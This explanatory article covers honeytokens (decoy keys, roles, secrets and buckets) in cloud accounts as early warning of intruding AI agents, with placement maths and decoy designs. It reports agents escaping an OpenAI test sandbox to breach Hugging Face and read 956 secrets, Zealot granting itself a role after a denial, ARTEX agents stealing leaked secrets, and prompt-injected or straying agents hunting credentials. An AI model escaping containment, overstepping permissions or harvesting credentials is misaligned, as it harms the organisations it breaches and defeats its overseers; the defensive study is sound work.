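# Honeytokens in cloud identity systems and workload APIs as early warning of intruding agents

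## What honeytokens are and how a cloud account handles identity

A honeytoken is a credential, identity or secret that a defender plants in a computer system and that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. An alarm goes off if anyone reads it, uses it or tries to take it over. Many vendors and writers call it a "canary". An organisation with a cloud account rents computers and storage from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Honeytokens in a cloud account are usually access keys, software identities and stored passwords, because an intruder needs these to get further. The intruder may be a person or an agent, meaning a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to pursue a goal over many steps.

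Symantec (2003), one of the first papers on the subject, defines a honeytoken as "a honeypot that is not a computer". Its main example is a hospital that adds a record for a fake patient, "John F. Kennedy", to its database. No doctor or nurse has a reason to open the record, so an employee who does is probably prying. The hospital can detect this without working out which of its hundreds of users may see which of its thousands of records.

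If intruders touch an object *m* times in some period and everyone else touches it *n* times, the chance that any one touch comes from an intruder is *m* / (*m* + *n*). Suppose staff use a real administrator's key 1,000 times a week and a thief uses it five times. About one use in 200 is then hostile, so an alarm on every use would be worthless. For a honeytoken, *n* is close to zero, so even a single touch deserves attention. It is never quite zero, because colleagues open things by mistake and inventory tools read everything. Lance Spitzner, who ran the honeypots mailing list's early discussion of honeytokens, guessed in an email that a site with 5,000 ordinary security alerts a day might get five or ten from a honeypot. His figures were an illustration and had not been measured, but the same reasoning applies to honeytokens.

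Use of a honeytoken suggests an intruder, but an unused honeytoken does not show that there is none. In *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, Bourke and Grzelak, two security staff at the software company Atlassian, tested this by deliberately leaking AWS keys to public websites every half hour for about a week. Outsiders tried 82% of the keys leaked on a code-hosting service. They tried only 9% of those on a text-sharing site within the week, although page views suggested that somebody had copied the keys within minutes.

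A honeypot, which predates the honeytoken, is a whole decoy machine or service. Fachkha (2016), in *Security Monitoring of the Cyber Space*, describes it as a computer system that its owner sets up to trap attackers. The simplest honeypots imitate a few network replies, and the most elaborate run a complete, unpatched operating system. Such a machine can capture an attacker's entire session, but its owner has to stop the attacker from taking it over. A honeytoken has no software to take over and takes almost no effort to copy, but it reveals less than a honeypot. It shows that someone tried a key, where they tried it from, and what they tried to do with it.

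Honeytokens and honeypots can work together. In another of Symantec's examples, the security team puts a fake email in the finance director's mailbox containing a login (the honeytoken) for a finance server (the honeypot). Anyone who connects with that login has been reading the director's mail. If every executive's mailbox holds a different login, the team can also tell whose mail was read.

### One request through a cloud account

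A billing program might run every night on a rented machine and read invoices from a storage folder. No person is present to type a password, so the program needs its own identity, called a service account. Identity and access management (IAM) is the cloud service that stores these identities and controls what each may do. Providers use different names for nearly everything in this area, and Microsoft describes the terminology as "inconsistent across the industry".

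| General term | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | AWS IAM | Cloud IAM | Microsoft Entra ID, with Azure role-based access control |
| Service account | IAM role or IAM user | Service account | Service principal or managed identity |
| Access key (long-lived) | Access key | Service account key | Client secret or certificate |
| Temporary credential | Temporary security credentials | Short-lived credentials | Access token |
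| Secret store | AWS Secrets Manager | Secret Manager | Azure Key Vault |
| Workload API (one example) | EC2 Instance Metadata Service | Compute Engine metadata server | Azure Instance Metadata Service |
| Audit log | CloudTrail | Cloud Audit Logs | Entra sign-in and audit logs, Azure activity log |

The billing program first needs a credential to prove its identity. This can be an access key, a long-lived pair of an identifier and a secret. Anyone who gets a copy can use it until the owner disables it, so Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* advises customers to choose something safer whenever they can. The program can instead use a temporary credential, which lasts from a few minutes to several hours before AWS stops recognising it, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. An access key left in a file can therefore serve as a honeytoken for years, while a temporary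 credential will have expired by the next day.

On AWS, temporary credentials usually come from a role. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that a role is an identity with permissions but no password or access key of its own. A person or program allowed to use the role "assumes" it and receives temporary credentials for one session. Google Cloud's counterpart is impersonation, in which one identity obtains the permissions of a service account.

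Running software gets its credentials from a workload API, an interface that provides them on request. The most common kind is a virtual machine's metadata service. Others are the API of Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, and the Workload API of SPIFFE, an open standard for software identities. Passwords that the cloud's identity system does not manage, such as the one for an old database, are kept in a secret store, which the program reads using its cloud credential.

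The billing program uses its credential to sign its request. It computes a signature with the secret half of the key, then sends the signature and the key's identifier, but not the secret itself. If the credential is temporary, AWS also requires a security token. In AWS's sample of a signed request, the header contains the key's identifier, the date, the region, the service name and the signature.

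IAM then does two things in order, which AWS's *How IAM works* sets out. It authenticates: it matches the credential to an identity that the account trusts. After that it authorises, by comparing the request with the written policies that apply to it. The comparison takes in the action, the resource, the identity, and circumstances such as the network address and the time. Leaving aside the account's all-powerful root user, the rules are these:

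- IAM refuses every request by default.
- A policy that explicitly allows the request overrides the default.
- If the organisation has set outer limits on the account or the identity, those must allow the request too.
- An explicit denial in any policy overrides every allow.

If the request passes, the storage service returns the invoices; otherwise, the program gets an error. Either way, the request should appear in the audit log, the provider's record of requests made to the account. Which requests are logged, and how quickly, depends on the service and the settings.

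A sample entry from AWS shows how much such a record holds. It describes a request to read a user's policy at 17:51:44 on 9 September 2024, and gives the network address, the command-line tool and its version, the key's identifier, and the role behind the request ("Admin"). It also shows that the session had begun 88 seconds earlier, without a second sign-in factor. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the record can show whether a temporary credential came from a machine's metadata service.

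Once a user assumes a role, the log entries for later requests show the role's identity instead of the user's, which makes those requests somewhat harder to trace to the user. An administrator can correct this by requiring a "source identity", a label that the user sets when assuming the role and that persists even if the session assumes a second role. On the other platforms, the record may be in any of several places. Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs* lists four kinds of log, and Microsoft records the sign-ins of service principals separately from those of managed identities.

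### Why a refused request is useful

Most honeytokens made from cloud keys depend on the order of those two steps. IAM authenticates the caller before it checks whether the request is allowed, so a key that belongs to a real identity with no permissions passes authentication and fails authorisation. The failed request still leaves a name, an address and a time in the audit log. AWS's *How can I get data to assist in troubleshooting IAM permission access* shows that a defender who searches the log for one identity's errors gets the time, the service, the attempted action and the word "AccessDenied".

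The key has to be genuine for this to work. A made-up string in the right format would fail authentication because it matches no identity in the account. AWS promises logs only for authenticated requests, so the defender could not count on seeing the attempt.

AWS's *GetCallerIdentity* describes a call that requires no permissions and returns the account number and the name of the identity behind a credential. It works even if an administrator's policy forbids it, because a refusal would reveal the same information. Someone who has just found a key and wonders whose it is has an obvious reason to make this call, and if the key is a honeytoken, the call uses it.

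Defenders can make a planted key harmless in two ways. Rapid7's *Early Warning Detectors Using AWS Access Keys as Honeytokens* (2017) creates a user with no permissions and relies on AWS to refuse its requests by default. Bourke and Grzelak attach a policy that denies every action on every resource. The explicit denial is more reliable because, under AWS's rules, it still applies if a colleague later grants the user a permission by mistake.

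Their system follows a typical sequence. The intruder tries the key, gets an error and carries on. The failure goes into a log file, and a small program searches the file for the identifiers of planted keys. When it finds one, it looks up where the defenders left that key and who is responsible for it, adds the address and the attempted action, and emails or pages someone.

A honeytoken can also be the target of a request. For example, an intruder might try to assume a decoy role or read a decoy password in a secret store. Some honeytokens can serve both ways, such as a Google Cloud service account, which is an identity that makes requests and also a resource that other identities can be allowed to use. When an intruder uses a planted key, the log shows the decoy itself as the requester, so the defender learns mainly where the key was lying. If the intruder instead tries to assume a decoy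 role or read a decoy secret, the log shows which real identity the intruder already controls. "Touch" here means reading a honeytoken, using it, or trying to assume it.

The practice is older than its name. Symantec's paper mentions mapmakers who were said to draw in towns that did not exist, to catch rivals copying their maps, and the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who planted files to follow a German hacker and told the story in *The Cuckoo's Egg*. Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word in February 2003, when he asked in a discussion of intrusion detection why decoys had to be machines or networks when accounts and documents would do. Symantec's paper says he coined it on the honeypots mailing list, but the archived message shows that he wrote to an intrusion detection list and that Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded the message to the honeypots list. AWS keys came into use as honeytokens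 more than a decade later. Rapid7, a security vendor, published instructions in 2016 in a post that also advertises an automation product. In 2017 Thinkst's *Canarytokens' new member* announced an AWS key in the company's free Canarytokens service, which spared defenders the work of building the alarm. Thinkst, which sells decoys commercially, warned that an alert could take up to 20 minutes to arrive. Atlassian's tool, SPACECRAB, then let organisations produce such keys in bulk in their own account.

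### Reconnaissance, and the agents that carry it out

An intruder who has just obtained a credential usually knows little about the account behind it. The intruder next checks which identity the credential belongs to, lists what the account contains and reads any secrets within reach. "Reconnaissance" here means this looking around after entry. Others use the word for an earlier stage. Fachkha applies it to scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. In MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, the word means preparation before an attack, and looking around inside is called "discovery".

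A honeytoken inside the account warns of an intruder only after the break-in, but the warning can still come before the critical action, the first step that does serious damage, such as gaining administrator rights or copying protected data. The lead time is the time from the delivery of the alarm to the critical action. If an intruder touches a honeytoken at 10:00, the alarm arrives at 10:05 and the intruder becomes an administrator at 10:20, the lead time is 15 minutes. If the intruder becomes an administrator at 10:03 instead, the lead time is minus two minutes.

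When the intruder is an agent, it matters who the agent works for. An attacking agent works for an outsider, who gives it a stolen credential or lets it find its own way in. It has no legitimate reason to be in the account, and all its requests are hostile.

The organisation's own agents differ from intruding ones because they have service accounts and real work to do. An outsider can hijack one through prompt injection, which means putting text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page or a support ticket. The model treats the text as an instruction and may start searching for passwords with the access the organisation gave it. An agent can also overstep its permissions with no outsider involved. For example, an agent told to repair a failing deployment might run into a permission error, search the disk for another credential, find the planted key and try it.

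A hijacked agent and a straying one can look the same in the audit log, because both make requests from the organisation's own machines under a valid identity. Microsoft has added a log type for agent activity, which may at least help a defender see that an agent made the request. To find out why the agent made it, the defender would have to look at what the agent had been reading and what its task was.

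According to an older Symantec paper, honeytokens were likely to be most useful against insiders, who know the environment and already have access to much of it. The paper also warned that an employee who copies a decoy research plan may be a thief or may simply be confused, and that other evidence is needed to tell which. The same caution applies to an organization's own agents. If one uses a honeytoken by mistake, the alarm is still correct because the agent had no reason to use it, but there may be no intruder.

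## Choosing where on an intruder's path to put honeytokens

A honeytoken raises an alarm only if an intruder finds and interacts with it. Defenders can't put decoys everywhere in a large cloud account, so they first have to work out where intruders go. Intruders who start with one stolen credential or control of one machine usually need the same things in roughly the same order.

| Step | What the intruder does | A honeytoken that could sit there |
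|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Takes over one machine or container, or obtains one working credential | An access key in a code repository |
| Search for credentials | Reads files, program settings, old versions of code and the metadata service | An access key in a settings file |
| Identity check | Asks the cloud whose credential this is and what it allows | Any planted key, since checking it already uses it |
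| Listing of resources | Lists roles, secrets, storage folders and databases | Decoy entries in those lists |
| Reading of secrets | Opens entries in the secret store | A decoy secret |
| Assumption of further roles | Exchanges one identity for another with wider permissions | A decoy role |
| Critical action | Becomes an administrator or copies protected data | None, because the warning would come too late |

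An intruder can see a honeytoken without triggering it. An intruder who lists every secret in an account sees the decoys' names, but the audit log shows only a list request, which inventory tools make every day. The intruder triggers a decoy only by opening it. Similarly, an intruder can copy a settings file containing a planted key and leave no trace in the cloud provider's log until somebody tries the key.

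Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, built an attacking agent called Zealot and ran it in a deliberately misconfigured Google Cloud environment. The team told Zealot only that it was on a virtual machine and should copy sensitive data out of BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets. Zealot scanned the network, found a weak web application on another machine, and used it to obtain a service account's token from the metadata server. It then checked the account's permissions and listed the datasets. It chose one because of its "production" label, but got an "Access Denied" error. It got around this by exporting the table to a new storage folder and granting itself the role it needed to read the folder.

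The first service account that Zealot controlled could do little, so the agent went back to scanning and only then found an account with wider permissions. People also had to step in when it spent a long time on a plainly irrelevant machine. The environment had deliberate weaknesses, so Zealot's success is weak evidence about the security of well-run accounts. The order of its steps is more useful to a defender because nobody had prescribed it.

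### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A real intrusion in July 2026 followed much the same steps. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when agents running those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human attacker directed them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were looking for material that would help them complete their test tasks.

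The agents got into Hugging Face through its workers, the machines that process the datasets users upload. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a specially made dataset caused a worker to return its internal settings, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The agents tested what they had found, and one told the others that a pair of cloud storage keys was valid and named the matching storage folder. They ran their first command on a worker at 16:07, eleven and a half hours after the settings leaked. A script they installed then sent back details of each worker's processes and network, along with temporary credentials from the metadata service.

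That evening the agents read secrets held in Kubernetes. They found a private key for the company's code repositories at 19:32 and a key for its internal network at 20:18. Shortly before midnight they used a worker's service account to read another secret, then used that secret to list about 54 Kubernetes clusters and gain administrator-level access to view one cluster's inventory. By OpenAI's count, they went from running code in one container to having administrator rights across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

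A key planted among the worker's settings could have warned Hugging Face before the agents ran their first command, if one of them had tried it. That is plausible because they habitually tested credentials. Ordinary alarms had fewer signs of intrusion to detect. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, which retells Hugging Face's timeline, points out that after the first break-in nearly every step used credentials that the systems accepted by design.

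Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, names a decoy for each of eleven steps in the incident. He writes for Tracebit, which sells those decoys, and he matched them to the steps in hindsight, without testing them. He grants that the agents might have finished without touching any, though he thinks that would be hard with decoys in so many places.

One production object that the agents read held 136 keys, according to Everywan, another retelling of the timeline. Kubernetes returns such an object whole, so a decoy key added to it would have gone out with the real ones, and the log would have shown a read of an object that ordinary software also reads. Hugging Face would have learned of the theft only if an agent had then tried the decoy. A separate decoy object that no program needs could have raised an alarm as soon as an agent read it.

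Permissions also limit which decoys an intruder can reach. One agent running GPT-5.6 used a worker machine's temporary credentials to look up the machine and its container. Kubernetes denied its requests for wider lists and for secrets. That agent could not have read a decoy secret in the cluster, although a refused request that names a decoy also counts as touching it.

On 19 July, agents made a broader sweep of OpenAI's own cloud account. They obtained IAM credentials from the metadata service, exploited service accounts with too many permissions, and collected further credentials, including some from Azure Key Vault, according to an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference quoted by Simon Willison, a developer who blogs about AI. According to OpenAI's report, they also listed and read 956 secrets in a cloud secret store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring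 tool.

An agent that reads a whole store is certain to read any decoy in it. But an alarm from a decoy there might have come too late, since copying hundreds of real secrets is already serious damage. OpenAI's monitoring tool gave an earlier warning when it reported unusual identity-related requests at 12:03 UTC. The report's timeline puts the sweep at 14:43, and staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37.

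### An intrusion that took five minutes

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes a faster kind of intrusion. Attackers used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which agents plan and carry out penetration tests, to search GitHub for application secrets. They then used the secrets to act inside the organisations that owned the applications.

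GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, describes one case in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. The agent found a leaked client secret, signed in to Microsoft Entra ID as the application's service principal, and began taking data from Azure Key Vault five minutes after the search started. A batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but the agent had corrected the mistake about 28 seconds later.

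Five minutes is a single observation, not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes. GitGuardian says the agent used ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed this case only to agentic software in general. Other intrusions took longer. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that one group went from first targeting to privileged access in just under three hours. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) relays a case from Google's researchers in which attackers took 15 minutes to get from a compromised account to deep system access.

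In the five-minute case, almost nothing separated the foothold from the critical action. The leaked secret was the foothold, the agent apparently needed no further role, and reading the vault was the critical action. The agent would have touched a decoy in the vault at about the time the theft began. If the alarm had then taken 20 minutes to arrive, the upper limit Thinkst gave in 2017 for its AWS keys, the lead time would have been about minus 20 minutes.

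A honeytoken would have been useful only earlier on the intruder's path, and the only earlier place was the repository. The drawback of putting a decoy client secret there is that strangers try whatever secrets they find in public, as the Atlassian experiment with leaked keys showed. If someone had tried the decoy, the company would have learned that someone was going through its code, but not that anyone was inside its account. That could still have been a good reason to check the repository for real secrets.

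GitGuardian also tested how thoroughly an agent searches. It set up a simulated GitHub repository with nine credentials in settings files, old versions of the code and side branches, and gave it to a version of ARTEX without a built-in secret scanner. Some prompts told the agent to look for secrets, and others asked only for an assessment of the repository's security. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It started looking for credentials within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt had not mentioned them. One of the credentials was an AWS key that a developer had supposedly deleted in the next version of the code.

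The article does not give the number of runs, and GitGuardian has an interest in showing that leaked secrets are easy to find. The test also stopped at discovery, because the model refused to use the credentials. If all nine had been access-key honeytokens, the agent would have found eight but triggered no alerts, because it did not use them. The rate of eight in nine does not mean that each decoy has an 89% chance of discovery. If the agent missed the same credential in every run, it would have missed a decoy in that spot every time.

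### Whether an agent must cross a honeytoken

Even an agent this thorough does not have to cross a honeytoken to reach its goal, however well the token is placed, because a honeytoken grants no access. An agent that tried a planted key on its way to the customer database could have skipped that step and still reached the database.

A decoy can still be on the path in a looser sense, and there are three ways to put it there:

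- It can replace a leak that the agent would have used. Suppose a developer once left an access key in a settings file. The defender disables that key and puts a honeytoken, a genuine key with no permissions, in the file instead.
- It can be one of several items that the agent has to inspect to find a real one. If a secret store holds 40 entries and their names do not show which one opens the database, the agent has to open some of them to find out.
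- It can sit in a source that every route begins by reading, such as the settings of the machine where the agent gained its foothold. The agent is then sure to see the honeytoken, but it may see a working credential beside it and try that one first.

None of this helps once the agent holds what it needs. On 19 July, agents running another OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left on an internal package server. They used it to create valid administrator credentials for that server, so they didn't need to look for a password. The agent in Microsoft's case was in a similar position once it had the client secret.

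How well honeytokens work depends partly on ordinary permissions. If a web server's credential can already read the customer database, an agent that steals it can go straight there. If the credential can read only the server's own files, the agent has to search, which gives it more chances to touch a decoy.

### Decoys beside a leak and in its place

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested two of these situations on a small web service that held made-up records. The service had one deliberate weakness, a debugging page that revealed the real key, which an agent could use to export the records.

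In Study 1 he left the leak open and put decoys beside it. The decoys were a backup file with a planted key and an outdated internal interface that the service's public documentation mentioned. In one version of the set-up, the interface returned an endless supply of false leads. The agent ran on a model with 9.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In both sessions with decoys, it read the debugging page, took the real key and exported the records in six requests and about a minute, without ever requesting a decoy. In a session without decoys, it also found the key but kept trying the wrong address for the export until its time ran out.

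Each version had only one session, so the result cannot show how often agents explore their surroundings, but it does show that they do not always do so. This agent had a working key and did not need to look further.

Study 2 used a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and 60 sessions in three equal groups. In the first group, the debugging page still leaked the real key. In the second, Ghifiardi had removed the page. In the third, the page contained a honeytoken, and the service cut off any client that used it.

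| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a honeytoken | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the one session where the honeytoken failed, the agent read the page but sent the service a different, unrecognised credential. It then kept requesting a page that did not exist until it ran out of turns.

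Ghifiardi matched the sessions in sets of three, one from each group, with the same task and random seed. In all 20 sets, the agent succeeded with the leak and failed with the honeytoken. If the defence had made no difference, each pair would have been equally likely to differ in either direction, so the chance of all 20 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million. But the agent failed just as completely when the page was gone, so closing the leak was enough to stop the theft. The honeytoken also revealed that someone had attempted it and which client it was.

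The two studies together do not quite show that a decoy in place of a leak works better than a decoy beside one. The model and the task changed between them, and the task in Study 2 specified which pages to look at, so the agent did not discover the honeytoken on its own. The honeytoken group also had no real key to compete with the planted one. Neither study ran a direct test, which would offer both keys on the same page and record which the agent tried first.

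The samples are also small. With no exports in 20 sessions, the true rate could be as high as 16%. The honeytoken worked in 19 sessions, for which the same method gives a range of about 76% to 99%. All the tests ran against one artificial service, and larger models may behave differently. However, Ghifiardi does not sell decoys, and he included a comparison with plain hardening, which he says much of the earlier work lacks.

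### How many decoys to put among the real secrets

When an agent has to search a secret store, the number of decoys matters, and a simple model gives a starting point. Suppose the store holds 40 secrets, 4 of them decoys, and an agent opens 10 at random. It misses every decoy only if all 4 are among the 30 secrets that it leaves closed. The chance that it touches at least one is therefore

1 − C(30,4) / C(40,4) = 1 − 27,405 / 91,390 ≈ 0.70,

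where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. In general, with *N* secrets, *d* decoys and *r* reads, the chance is 1 − C(*N*−*r*,*d*) / C(*N*,*d*). With a single decoy among the 40 it would be only 0.25. With 4 decoys it rises from 0.43 for an agent that opens 5 secrets to 0.95 for one that opens 20.

A decoy gives little early warning if the agent touches it after finding the right secret, so the order matters too. Suppose only one of the 36 real secrets leads to the goal, and the agent opens secrets at random until it finds that one. The useful secret and the 4 decoys are equally likely to be the first of the five opened, so the agent meets a decoy before the useful secret with probability 4/5. If nine of the real secrets would work, the probability falls to 4/13, or about 0.31. Decoys are therefore less effective at protecting a store full of powerful secrets than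 one where most secrets give little access.

Real agents choose what to read by name rather than at random, as Zealot did when it picked the dataset labelled "production". Suppose an agent shortlists the 20 most promising names and opens 10 of them at random. If all 4 decoys are on the list, the chance that it opens at least one rises from 0.70 to 0.96. With one decoy on the list the chance is 0.50, and with none it is zero. A defender can raise the chance by giving decoys the kind of name an intruder would look for.

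Some agents read far more than a quarter of what they find. The agents in OpenAI's account read 956 secrets. Help Net Security quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that frameworks such as ARTEX "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they come across. Such an agent will almost certainly touch a decoy, even if there is only one. The agency also warned that future frameworks may be quieter.

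Other factors lower the figure. An agent may stop at the first credential that works, as Ghifiardi's did, or suspect that an entry is a decoy and leave it alone. It may also lack permission to open the part of the store that holds the decoys. Cooperation between agents can lower or raise the figure. The agents at Hugging Face posted credentials on a shared message board, so one agent could read a secret for many, which means fewer reads of the store. But any agent that read the board might have tried a planted key posted there.

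The figure of 0.70 is therefore best used to compare arrangements, because the true chance could be almost anything, depending on how the agent chooses.

### Comparing places on an attack graph

A defender who can deploy only a few honeytokens has to compare places in different parts of the account. An attack graph helps by mapping what an intruder can reach from each point, with an arrow wherever one identity or secret gives access to something else.

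Take an online shop whose web server an agent has broken into. The agent wants the customer data. Every route begins with the server's settings, where the agent finds the server's own cloud credential. From there the graph has three branches:

- server settings → secret store → database password → customer data
- server settings → deployment role → backups → customer data
- server settings → build system → altered program → customer data

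Suppose the agent takes the secret-store branch half the time, the deployment role 30% of the time and the build system 20% of the time. The defender can plant an access key in the server settings, which all the routes share, or 4 decoys in the secret store, which is on only one route. If an agent that sees the planted key tries it 60% of the time, the key catches 60% of intrusions. An agent that reaches the store has a 70% chance of touching a decoy, but only half of the intrusions go that way, so the decoys catch 0.5 × 0.70, or 35%. A decoy in the build system would catch only 20% even if every agent that got there touched it.

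With both the planted key and the store decoys in place, an agent on the secret-store branch has a 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 chance of escaping notice, if the two chances are independent. The defender then catches 88% of intrusions on that branch and 60% of the rest, or 74% overall.

The shared step is the better place only assuming that agents try the planted key 60% of the time. If they tried it less than 35% of the time, the store would be better. Study 1 of *Optional Traps* gives some reason to worry that the rate might be that low, since the planted key in the server settings is right beside a working credential.

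Lead time is a clearer reason to choose the shared step. Suppose the agent tries the planted key in the settings after one minute, opens the decoy secret in the store after four and copies the data after six. If every alarm takes three minutes to arrive, the key's alarm arrives two minutes before the data is copied and the decoy's arrives one minute after.

A honeytoken's location also affects what the defender learns. A key planted in the server settings shows where the intruder came in only if each machine has its own key. Cox recommends separate keys for this reason, and Tracebit sells a product that plants them automatically. However, the organisation's own software and agents also work at shared steps, so they may trigger honeytokens there by accident more often than in a rarely used part of the account.

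The example assumes an agent that follows one branch at a time, but frameworks such as ARTEX may follow several at once. According to Cybersecurity360, ARTEX keeps its own graph. One agent reads the graph and assigns short tasks to other agents, which add what they discover to it. If such a system explored all three branches at once, the store decoys would catch 70% of intrusions instead of 35%. But the agent that opened a decoy might not be the one closest to the customer data, so the lead time would depend on how soon the fastest agent reached that data.

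## Creating honeytokens in the identity and secret stores

After choosing places on an intruder's path, defenders must decide which honeytokens to put there. Six kinds suit the identity and secret stores of a cloud account. In the table, "bucket" is the AWS and Google Cloud term for a storage folder.

| Honeytoken | What the intruder sees | What counts as a touch | When it usually happens | What the alarm shows |
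|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access key of a user without permissions | A working key in a file, repository or secret | Any request signed with the key | At the identity check | Where the key lay |
| Temporary credential | The same, with a session token added | Any request signed with it before it expires | At the identity check | Where it lay, and that the theft was recent |
| Decoy role | A name in the list of roles | An attempt to assume it | After the listing of resources | Which real identity the intruder controls |
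| Decoy service account or service principal | A name in a list, or its credential in a file | Use of the credential, or an attempt to take over the identity | Early for the credential, later for a takeover | Where the credential lay, or which real identity the intruder controls |
| Decoy secret | A name in the list of secrets | Opening it | At the reading of secrets | Which real identity the intruder controls |
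| Decoy bucket | A name in the list of buckets | Listing its contents or opening a file in it | Soon after the listing of resources | Which real identity the intruder controls |

A planted credential usually gives the earliest warning, because an intruder triggers the alarm just by checking whose it is. When Atlassian announced its SPACECRAB tool, it said that most attackers it had detected searched for passwords and keys as soon as they got in, then tried them on other services. Decoy roles, secrets and buckets give a later warning, because an intruder needs a working identity to see them. But their alerts show which identity the intruder used, so the defender knows which credential to disable.

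### Long-lived keys and temporary credentials

An AWS access key belongs to an IAM user. According to Tracebit, the decoy vendor, an AWS account can hold at most 5,000 users with two active keys each, so one account can hold up to 10,000 planted keys. Real users count towards the limit, so an account with 1,000 of them has room for 4,000 decoy users and 8,000 planted keys.

Temporary credentials have no such limit because AWS does not store them. The session token holds the encrypted information AWS needs to check a request. Tracebit gives the maximum lifetime of temporary credentials as 36 hours, but AWS allows that only for credentials that an IAM user requests. A role's session lasts at most 12 hours.

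A company that wants a different honeytoken on each of 15,000 machines needs two AWS accounts if it uses long-lived keys, and it creates each key only once. If it uses 12-hour credentials instead, it needs only one role but has to issue at least 30,000 credentials a day. If the renewal program fails on a Friday evening, every decoy will have expired by Saturday morning, and an intruder who tries one on Sunday may raise no alarm.

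A short lifetime also means that a thief who tries the credential too late escapes detection. When Bourke and Grzelak leaked keys to a text-sharing site, the first attempts to use them came between 12 and about 48 hours later. A 12-hour credential would have expired before any of those attempts, and a 36-hour one before some of them.

Tracebit argues for temporary credentials because they narrow the investigation after an alarm. A key planted two years ago could have been stolen at any time since, whereas a temporary credential must have been stolen within the last 36 hours, which leaves the defender far fewer logs to search. Replacing long-lived keys every month provides part of the same benefit by limiting the possible time of theft to the last month.

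Another advantage of long-lived keys is that AWS keeps a rough record of when each one was last used and with which service, so a defender can check a planted key even without the audit log. Tracebit knows of no such record for temporary credentials and thinks AWS is unlikely to add one. It also found that the identifiers of temporary credentials sometimes repeat when a defender issues very many of them, so the defender has to add a unique label, for example in the session name.

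Long-lived keys are the simpler choice for repositories, secret stores and other places where nothing renews the contents. Temporary credentials suit machines that already receive new credentials every few hours, where a long-lived key might look out of place.

### Decoy roles and service accounts

Every AWS role has a trust policy, which lists who may assume it. A defender can write the trust policy of a decoy role in two ways:

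- **Closed.** The policy admits only an identity that nobody uses. AWS refuses the intruder's attempt, and the refused request is the touch.
- **Open.** The policy admits every identity in the account, and a second policy denies the role everything. The attempt succeeds, but the intruder receives a temporary credential that opens nothing. Every request made with it is another touch.

The open version reveals more, because the later requests show what the intruder wanted. But if a colleague removes the denial and attaches a real permission, anyone in the account can use the decoy to gain that permission. The closed version stays harmless after the same mistake because the intruder cannot assume the role. However, an intruder who reads the trust policy first may see that the attempt would fail and not make it. The closed version is the better choice for a defender who cannot watch permissions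 closely.

Accidental attempts to use a decoy role should be rare. A program assumes only the roles named in its settings, so most accidents come from people who pick the wrong role from a menu and from the organisation's own agents when they look for a way around a permission error.

On Google Cloud, the equivalent touch is an attempt to impersonate a decoy service account. On Azure, an intruder with enough rights over an application can add a client secret to it and then sign in as its service principal. Adding a secret to a decoy application also counts as a touch, because nobody has a legitimate reason to do it.

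### Decoy secrets and buckets

A decoy secret takes very little effort to make, but the defender has to decide whether an intruder should be able to read it. A request to read it raises an alarm even if the cloud refuses, so a defender who wants only one alarm doesn't need to grant access. To use the contents as a second honeytoken, the defender has to give read access to the identities an intruder is likely to steal, so that the intruder receives them.

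A decoy bucket, which can hold a few invented files, attracts intruders looking for data rather than passwords. On AWS, the defender must turn on extra logging because by default CloudTrail does not record who opens individual files. Buckets also get more legitimate access than secrets do, for example from backup programs and tools that scan storage for personal data.

Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* describes a free tool that creates both kinds, along with decoy database tables, message queues and entries in Parameter Store, a second AWS service in which programs keep settings and passwords. It makes no decoy users or roles. The account's owner goes through three steps:

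1. The owner creates a role that lets Thinkst's service list the names of these five kinds of resource in one region, but not read their contents.
2. The service passes the names to Google's Gemini model, which proposes similar names and some more enticing ones. The number of proposed decoys depends on how many real resources the account has. The owner can change, add or remove any of them.
3. The owner runs Terraform, a program that builds cloud resources from a written description. Terraform creates the decoys and a filter that forwards events about them, and only those, to Thinkst.

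Thinkst expects the AWS bill to be a few dollars a month. Most of that is for the decoy secrets, which cost $0.40 each per month, so ten cost $4. AWS also charges for reads, but a decoy gets almost none.

The company deletes its half of the access arrangement once the design is finished, so it can no longer list the account's resources. By then, however, the resource names have passed through two outside companies, and they can reveal customers or unannounced projects. An organisation concerned about this can build the same decoys by hand. Thinkst says it added the feature partly because it was "a fun challenge", and it doubts that decoys need to blend in so closely.

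### A planted key inside a decoy secret

A defender can put a planted access key inside a decoy secret. Opening the secret raises one alarm, and trying the key raises another.

The two alarms provide different information. Suppose the first shows that the web server's role opened the secret, and the second shows a request signed with the planted key ten seconds later from an address outside the company. The defender now knows which identity the intruder controls and that the contents of the secret have left the account. The short gap also means that the intruder is probably a program.

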